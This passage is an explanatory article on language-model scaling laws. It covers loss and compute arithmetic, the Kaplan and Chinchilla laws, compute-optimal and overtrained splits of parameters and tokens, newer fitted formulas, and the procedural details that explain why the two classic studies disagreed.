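# Scaling laws for language models and the case for data efficiency

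## What is a scaling law for language models?

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that estimates how well a model will predict text. Its inputs are the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computation used in training. To find the formula, researchers train a series of models, measure the error of each and fit a curve to the results. The curve is useful because it may also hold for models larger than those in the series. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the field, describes developers who rely heavily on scaling laws for crucial training decisions and who extrapolate the settings of large models from much smaller runs.

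### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are usually short words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) started with 16.2 billion words of web text, which became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Their vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, had 50,257 entries. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters.

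Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. Greene (2026) describes the pretraining procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The parameters start at random values. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, a formula scores how far off the predictions were, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the parameters to make the true text more probable. This repeats over a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues roughly that post-training gives the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining.

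The classic scaling laws describe only pretraining, so they leave out gains from later training, which can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

### Loss

The error that scaling laws predict is the loss: the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true next token. For a text of T tokens,

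L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(true token, given the tokens before it).

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model, starting from "I", gives a probability of 0.10 to "really", 0.50 to "like" and 0.02 to "chocolate". (These probabilities are invented.) The negative natural logarithms are 2.303, 0.693 and 3.912, which add up to 6.908. Dividing by three gives a loss of 2.303. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.04, which would lower that token's negative logarithm by 0.693 and the loss to 2.072. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

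The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the first example it is exactly 10, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Writers often say "perplexity" when they are quoting its logarithm.

Loss also measures compression. If the logarithms are in base 2, a token's negative log probability is the minimum number of bits needed to record it so that someone with the same model can recover it exactly. The three tokens above would take about 10 bits in total. According to Greene, practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of that minimum even for long sequences. This is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), can describe pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. He argues in the post that rival developers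 should use loss as a common measure of progress.

Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which is not used in training, because a model can memorise its training data and score well on it without learning anything that carries over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens.

A loss figure means little unless the test text and tokenizer are known. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that sample and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to OpenAI's figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means that the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged as a geometric mean, rose from about 37% to about 40%. Small research models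 often have losses above 3 on ordinary web text. Part of that gap is due to model quality and part to the test text, since code and web prose are not equally predictable.

Loss also depends on the tokenizer, which Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) counts among the obvious problems with comparing laboratories by their loss. Suppose a model assigns one page a total negative log probability of 600. If the tokenizer cuts the page into 250 tokens, the loss is 2.4 per token. If it cuts the same page into 200 longer tokens, the loss is 3.0, although the page is no harder to predict.

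### Training compute

Three letters recur in the literature. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. A simple rule connects them:

C ≈ 6ND.

The six comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

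Under this rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A machine that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 33 hours. Training a model with 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens would take the same amount of compute, so anyone with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. The Kaplan law of 2020 and the Chinchilla law of 2022 give different answers for the best split.

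The rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones in its context. By their formulas, the ratio of this omitted computation to the computation the rule counts is the context length divided by twelve times the network's width. For a width of 4,096, that is about 2% with a context of 1,024 tokens and 100% with a context of 49,152 tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues also excluded the parameters that store the vocabulary, whereas the Chinchilla researchers included them. The choice matters most for small models, where the vocabulary takes up a larger share of the parameters.

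D counts all the tokens processed in training, including repeats. One full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Training a model for four epochs on 5 billion unique tokens gives D = 20 billion, as does training it for one epoch on 20 billion unique tokens. The two runs use the same amount of compute, but the first needs only a quarter as much unique text, and they may well end at different losses.

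### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, of the form y = axᵇ. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b log x, so a power law is a straight line on a chart where both axes are logarithmic, and the exponent b is its slope.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported an exponent of about −0.066 for models that predict the next word. The table applies that exponent to an assumed starting loss of 5.00.

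| Training words | Log₁₀ of words | Loss | Log₁₀ of loss | Drop in loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 5.00 | 0.699 | |
| 10 million | 7 | 4.30 | 0.633 | 0.70 |
| 100 million | 8 | 3.69 | 0.567 | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 3.17 | 0.501 | 0.52 |

Each tenfold increase in text multiplies the loss by 0.859, which lowers its logarithm by 0.066. The absolute improvement shrinks with each step, while the extra text required grows from 9 million words for the first step to 900 million for the last. At this exponent, doubling the text cuts the loss by about 4.5%, and halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much text.

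Small differences in the exponent therefore matter a great deal. Much of the earlier theory predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5 four times the data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues found values between about −0.07 and −0.35 in most of their tests, with language at the shallow end. For speech recognition they measured roughly −0.30, at which ten times the data halves the error rate. (The speech figure is for wrongly transcribed characters and the language figure is for loss, so the comparison is loose.)

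A pure power law would take the loss all the way to zero, but the loss on real text cannot reach zero because many different words can reasonably follow "I really like". Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve with three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, the loss follows a power law until it reaches a floor that more data cannot lower. Later formulas often include this floor as a constant, L = E + axᵇ, where E is the irreducible loss. On a log-log plot, L − E is then a straight line, while L itself bends as it nears the floor. None of the real applications in the 2017 study had reached the floor.

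### From learning curves to planned training runs

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites a 2015 study that had observed a power law in a learning curve. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues, then at Baidu, found power laws in all four fields they tested, which were translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size on each piece. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

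The 2017 work also found that better architectures moved the line down without making it steeper. Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent on word prediction, and a change of training algorithm shifted the curve for character prediction by about 5% but barely changed its slope. If that held generally, a better design would help as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, but would not change the rate at which further data helps. This evidence comes from older kinds of network trained on datasets that are tiny by present standards, so it is more a reason to look for steeper curves than proof that none exist.

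The same researchers already proposed using the curves for planning. The best model size in their word experiments grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the data, so ten times the text needed about five times the parameters and, by the 6ND rule, about 50 times the compute. They also treated a departure from the line as a sign of a badly tuned run, and found that larger batches and learning rates closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it can bias the science, because retuning only the runs that miss the line tends to make the results fit it.

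In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They fitted loss against parameters, data and compute together, and some trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers could then fit the law on small training runs, extrapolate to a larger compute budget, and estimate how large the model should be and how much text it would need. The largest laboratories still do this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

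### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

A training method is data-efficient if it needs little unique text to reach a given loss, and compute-efficient if it needs few operations to reach it. A change to the method can improve both, or improve one and worsen the other.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of the second kind in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. Their best recipe repeats the text for many epochs, penalises large parameters much more strongly to discourage memorisation, and averages the predictions of several separately trained models (ensembling). They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. This data-efficiency multiplier compares the two recipes' extrapolated limits with unlimited compute, rather than the results of a single pair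 of training runs.

The 6ND rule can be used to estimate how much more compute it takes to train on less text. Training one model of 300 million parameters for a single pass over 1 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Training five such models for 16 passes each over the same 200 million tokens means processing 16 billion tokens in total, which takes 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If both approaches reached the same loss, the second would have used a fifth of the text and 16 times the compute. That trade might suit someone who has run out of text, but not someone short of processors.

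Developers can also use more data to save compute. Hestness and colleagues noted that arithmetic with fewer digits makes a model somewhat less accurate but much faster to train, and that a larger model and more data could recover the lost accuracy. This trade made sense as long as text seemed unlimited.

A language model's loss depends on both compute and data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute is growing about fourfold a year, while text on the web is growing 3% a year. Methods that need less text to reach the same loss should therefore become more valuable, which is the case for research on data efficiency.

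## How much do compute and data lower a model's loss?

Most later work on this question builds on two studies. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published separate laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different formula and concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text.

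### The Kaplan laws

Kaplan and colleagues varied one factor at a time and kept the others plentiful. For model size, they trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on their whole dataset until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained a single 36-layer design on subsets of the text and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped improving. For compute, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each budget. Each series gave a power law (with C converted here to FLOPs):

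L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents set the rate of improvement.

| Factor | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens, D | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, C | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

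Compute has the smallest exponent because increasing either the number of parameters or the amount of text requires more of it. Ten times the compute is not enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text.

The laws for N and D each assume that the other factor is unlimited. A joint law covers the case where both are finite:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are the constants and exponents of the two separate laws, whose values changed slightly when the researchers refitted them. The formula reduces to L(N) with unlimited data, because the second term vanishes, and to L(D) with unlimited parameters. When both are finite, the larger term largely determines the loss, and increasing only the quantity in the smaller term, whether parameters or data, helps little. To keep data from becoming the bottleneck, a model eight times as large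 needs roughly five times the text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". For a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, so a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Large models learned more from each token, and reaching a given loss took the least compute when a very large model was trained and stopped early, with its loss still about 10% above its eventual level.

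"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed that its own laws could not all hold indefinitely. If the amount of text grows only as C^0.27, where C is training compute, the data law allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^−0.03, but the compute law predicts a fall of C^−0.05. The two curves cross at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. The researchers described that point as many orders of magnitude away and guessed that it might mark the best performance a Transformer could reach. In 2021, DeepMind trained Gopher with nearly that much compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs.

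### The Chinchilla law

By then developers were putting most of their extra compute into size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three processed between 270 and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested whether this was a good use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

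- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and, at every level of compute, picked out whichever run had the lowest loss.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss against size made a valley, and its lowest point gave the best size.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

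The formula is the one usually called the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to its limited training text. Ten times the parameters cuts the size term by 54%, and ten times the tokens cuts the data term by 48%. These exponents look far steeper than the 2020 ones, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The Kaplan exponents describe the whole loss, and the Chinchilla exponents only the part above E.

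All three methods led to the conclusion that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The best size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively, against C^0.73 in the Kaplan study. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the Kaplan exponents call for 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text, whereas equal growth means 32 times as much of each. (Differences in how the two groups counted parameters and tuned their runs explain most of the disagreement.)

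The researchers tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach only 63.4%. On 62 BIG-bench tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Gopher scored higher on only four.

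The fitted formula shows that Gopher was trained on far too little text for its number of parameters. Its size term adds only 0.05 to its predicted loss of 1.99, while its data term adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.08, the data term is 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94.

Two large runs are weak evidence for a law, and these two also used different optimisers and slightly different tokenizers. A smaller experiment was better controlled. For 10²¹ FLOPs, the Kaplan law predicted that the best size was 4.68 billion parameters, and the new analysis predicted 2.86 billion. The researchers trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

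### Deriving the best split

The Chinchilla formula and the rule C = 6ND are enough to work out the best N and D for any budget. For a fixed budget D = C/(6N), and substituting this into the formula leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

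Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. If one of them would help more, the developer should move compute towards it. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the published constants, G is 1.34, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. (The paper has 0.46 and 0.54, presumably from unrounded constants.) When N and D grow at these rates, the gap between the loss and its floor, E, shrinks as C^−0.154, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

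The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter does not come from this formula. It comes from the other two methods, as the ratios implied by the paper's own estimates show:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter, from the lowest training curves | From the nine fixed budgets | From the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
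| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

Chinchilla's ratio was exactly 20 tokens per parameter, which helped people remember the number. The rule makes it easy to choose a model size for a given compute budget. If D = 20N, then C = 120N², so the best model size N is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget, that gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

### A worked example with capped data

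A budget of 6 × 10²² FLOPs is about a tenth of Gopher's and makes C/6 equal to 10²². For this budget, the formulas above give N = 1.34 × (10²²)^0.4516, or 11.6 billion parameters, and D = 10²²/N, or 863 billion tokens. The size term is then 0.154 and the data term is 0.187, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.154 + 0.187 = 2.031.

Suppose only 86.3 billion tokens of text exist, a tenth of the ideal amount, and the developer trains the model on them once. The developer can still use the whole compute budget by making the model ten times larger.

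| Plan | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 11.6 billion | 863 billion | 0.154 | 0.187 | 2.031 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 22.4 billion | 447 billion | 0.123 | 0.225 | 2.038 |
| Capped data, whole budget spent | 116 billion | 86.3 billion | 0.070 | 0.356 | 2.116 |
| Capped data, original model size | 11.6 billion | 86.3 billion | 0.154 | 0.356 | 2.200 |
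| Capped data, unlimited parameters | unlimited | 86.3 billion | 0 | 0.356 | 2.046 |

The cap raises the loss from 2.031 to 2.116 even when the developer uses the full compute budget. With enough text, the developer could reach 2.116 with 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs, so the shortage wastes more than three quarters of the compute. Even with unlimited parameters, the loss on the capped text would be 2.046, which is still worse than that of the 11.6-billion-parameter model with enough data. Training on the same text several times would undo some of the increase caused by the cap, but this formula does not account for repetition.

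In the row for 20 tokens per parameter, the loss is only 0.007 higher than at 74, the formula's best ratio for this budget. Loss changes so little near its minimum that small measurement errors can move the estimated best ratio a long way, and a developer who misses that ratio by a factor of two or three raises the loss only slightly.

### Why developers overtrain

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. That calculation leaves out the compute needed to use the model after training. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, so halving the parameters roughly halves the compute per token. Developers therefore often overtrain, which means choosing a smaller model and training it on more text than the compute-optimal amount.

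In the example above, a model of 5.8 billion parameters would match the loss of the 11.6-billion-parameter model if it trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens instead of 863 billion, which would take 21% more compute. After training, it would use about 12 billion fewer operations per token, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after 1.1 trillion tokens, which a busy service can process. Shrinking the model further soon takes much more training compute. A model a quarter of the original size would need 10 trillion tokens and 2.9 times the original compute.

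Some systems generate many answers to a question and keep the best one, which makes the compute used to run the model matter even more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining makes the best use of total compute when that total includes this repeated sampling.

Recent models are trained on token counts far from 20 per parameter. The table draws on *training tokens per parameter*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and on the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of open-weight models through February 2026. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. Their ratio depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones.

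| Model | Date | Training tokens | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 70 billion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 405 billion | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 32 billion | 32 billion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
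| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 16 | 484 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 trillion | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 833 | 7,143 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 744 billion | 40 billion | 38 | 713 |

Training compute and running costs depend mainly on the active parameters, and by that count all the recent models except Llama 3.1 405B are heavily overtrained. By total parameters, Kimi K2 is below the Chinchilla ratio. Neither count exactly matches the one behind that ratio, which was derived in 2022 from models that use every parameter for every token.

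Some high ratios don't reflect a careful calculation. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the same 36 trillion tokens, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. The company already had the text, and training such a small model on all of it took comparatively little compute. Overtraining generally uses extra text to save compute later, so it increases the demand for text.

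### What the laws hold fixed

The formulas describe one kind of network reading one mixture of text once. Each of these conditions matters when someone applies the constants elsewhere.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiments on a different web dataset and on computer code. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 on the web text and C^0.53 on the code, so the advice to grow parameters and tokens together carried over. The constants don't carry over, because they depend on the text and the tokenizer.

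**Architecture.** Among Transformers, the model's shape has little effect on loss. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. Other kinds of network can behave quite differently. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studied networks whose units communicate in brief pulses and found a best ratio of only 3.5 to 4.9 tokens per parameter, at compute budgets far below those of commercial models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each of three architectures rather than assume the same constants for all of them.

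D counts every token as new. The runs behind the 2022 fit all stopped before completing one pass over the data. Chinchilla's own training repeated some text, with 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia articles and 1.24 over its main web collection.

### Newer fits

No single set of constants has replaced those of 2022. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated them from the original experiments and found errors in the published fit. DeepMind never released the raw results, so the 2024 team read 245 data points off the published charts. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which tests a newer formula, still relies on those points.

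A change to the formula itself comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*. In the Chinchilla law the size and data terms simply add up, which implies that extra parameters help equally whether the model has read a little text or a lot. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, found that this is wrong at the extremes, and that increasing both factors together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Their formula adds one exponent, k:

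L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. They fitted both versions to Farseer, a public set of 404 runs, and to SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs of their own.

| Formula and data | E | A | α | B | β | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original runs (2022) | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Chinchilla, SK-Grid | 1.75 | 500 | 0.34 | 710 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Skaling, SK-Grid | 1.14 | 5.3 million | 0.73 | 7.1 million | 0.63 | 0.31 |
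| Chinchilla, Farseer | 0.45 | 48 | 0.27 | 110 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Skaling, Farseer | 0.03 | 290 | 0.32 | 6,000 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The extra exponent improves predictions more for some sets of training runs than for others. For SK-Grid models that were larger and trained on more text than any in the fit, it reduced the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the corresponding Farseer runs, the error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, and on the original Chinchilla measurements the formulas with and without the extra exponent were about equally accurate.

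The estimates of E in the table should be read cautiously because they depend on the formula used. On the same SK-Grid runs, E is 1.75 under the Chinchilla formula and 1.14 under the Skaling formula. On Farseer it is almost zero, but Videau and colleagues do not conclude that loss can fall to zero, because none of their runs came close enough to the floor to show where it is. The data exponent also depends on the formula. For a model of unlimited size, reducible loss falls as D^(−βk) under the Skaling formula, which is about D^−0.20 on SK-Grid, compared with D^−0.31 under the Chinchilla formula. Under the Skaling formula, more text therefore reduces loss more slowly, but there is more loss left to remove.

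The choice of formula can also greatly change the best split. Raising the sum to the power k does not move its lowest point, so the derivation above still works, but the fitted constants differ. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on Farseer, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter and the Skaling formula between 20 and 40. The Skaling ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer but rises on SK-Grid.

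*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why the best ratio of tokens to parameters is so unstable. It proposes that the true value of both exponents is about 1/3 and that only the coefficients vary. If the size term is a/N^(1/3) and the data term is b/D^(1/3), the best ratio is (b/a)³, so a data coefficient 26% higher doubles it. The reducible loss would then fall as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute would remove 32% of it, close to the 30% implied by the constants of 2022.

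## How is a scaling law measured, and how can the fit mislead?

The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies both fitted curves to Transformer losses but disagreed about how quickly the best model size grows with compute C (C^0.73 versus roughly C^0.50). Later researchers traced most of the gap to ordinary details of the procedure.

### The steps of a scaling study

The models used to fit a scaling law usually have to belong to one family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a family as models that share an architecture and a source of training text and differ only in their number of parameters and training tokens.

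Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, document each step in unusual detail. They designed 16 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times as large as the one before. They set 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, each double the previous one. By the 6ND rule, a model with 500 million parameters can train on about 8.5 billion tokens at the largest budget.

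The next step is to tune the training settings. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. It normally follows a schedule, rising from near zero during a warmup period and later decaying, often along a cosine curve. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between updates. The best values of all these settings change with model size, so using the same values throughout makes some models perform worse than they could. Porian and colleagues searched for good settings on their smaller models and fitted further power laws to choose settings for the larger ones. The search took 2.04 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the 1.54 × 10²⁰ they used for a scaling experiment.

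They measured loss on 160 million held-out tokens each time a run's compute reached one of the budgets. A single run can supply measurements for several budgets if the learning rate is constant, but not if it decays, because halfway through a long decay the loss is higher than it would be if the decay had finished there. Training a separate run for each budget roughly doubled the compute required.

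The last two steps are to fit the curve and test it on a larger run that was not used in the fit. Porian and colleagues trained their 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and its loss of 2.943 matched the predicted trend. This was a mild test because the run used only three times the largest compute budget in the fit. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicting the loss of large runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

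Researchers can also improve a scaling law's predictions without training more models, by including losses from partway through training in the fit. Choshen and colleagues found this when they fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to 485 published models.

### Three ways to find the best split

The three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to find the best model size can go wrong in different ways.

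One way to measure a scaling law is to plot loss against compute for models of different sizes and trace the envelope, which is the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. Small models improve quickly and then flatten out, and larger models overtake them. A power law fitted to the size of the best model at each amount of compute gives the rate at which the optimal size grows. The method relies on losses from the middle of training, so it is sensitive to the learning-rate schedule.

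An **IsoFLOP curve** plots loss against the logarithm of model size for models trained with the same compute. Loss falls and then rises along the curve, and a parabola fitted to it estimates the minimum. Fitting a power law to the minima from several compute budgets gives N = kCᵃ, where N is the model size with the lowest loss and C is compute.

The valley is not quite a parabola. In noise-free simulations, Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* found that the method recovers the true minimum only if the size and data exponents are equal. Otherwise one side of the valley is steeper. The valley is lopsided in the same way at every budget, so the parabola misses the minimum by the same factor each time, which makes the estimate of k wrong but leaves the exponent a accurate. The error can be small. With the 2022 constants and sizes from a tenth to ten times the best, the parabola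 overestimates the best size by about 3%.

**A parametric fit.** To fit the Chinchilla formula to all the runs at once, Hoffmann and colleagues chose the values of E, A, α, B and β that minimise

Σ Huber(ln predicted loss − ln measured loss).

The fit compares logarithms of the loss, so a 1% error counts equally at a loss of 2 and a loss of 4. The Huber function limits the influence of outliers. For a difference r between the predicted and measured log loss, it equals r²/2 when |r| is no larger than a threshold δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise. With the threshold of 0.001 used in this fit, a run 5% off the curve counts about 100 times as much as a run 0.1% off, compared with 2,500 times for ordinary squared errors.

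No algebraic solution exists, so a program adjusts the constants step by step until the total error stops falling. The program can stop at a poor fit, so researchers usually run it from many starting points. The Chinchilla fit used a grid of 4,500.

The parametric fit is the most useful of the three for questions about data, because it predicts the loss for any combination of parameters and tokens, including ones far from the best split. But its predictions also depend on the formula having the right shape.

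### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues, who had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Two studies in 2024 tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the difference.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song looked instead at Kaplan's decision not to count the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, they estimated that a network with N other parameters has about 47,491 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. For N = 1 million, that is 4.7 million, or 83% of the total. For N = 1 billion, it is less than 5%. Leaving them out reduces the count by a much larger fraction for small models than for large ones, which makes the best model size seem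 to grow faster with compute than it does.

To see whether this was enough, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. When they left out the embeddings, the fitted exponent was 0.74 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with corrected ones. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, for which the exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

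Porian and colleagues analysed more than 900 training runs and found further causes. Kaplan and colleagues had originally found an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues first reproduced a value close to 0.88, then changed the procedure one step at a time on two sets of web text.

| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
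|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune settings for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understated the computation by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

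Kaplan's schedule warmed up the learning rate over the first 1.57 billion tokens of every run. For small models, this warmup was longer than the best amount of training, so they had to process extra tokens to reach a useful learning rate. This inflated the best token count at low compute budgets. The count therefore grew little at higher budgets, and nearly all the extra compute seemed to belong in larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

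Large batches also hurt the small models. At about 524,000 tokens per batch, the best run for a small model had only a few hundred updates. Smaller batches helped, but only after the researchers adjusted a setting in the training algorithm that smooths out noise between updates.

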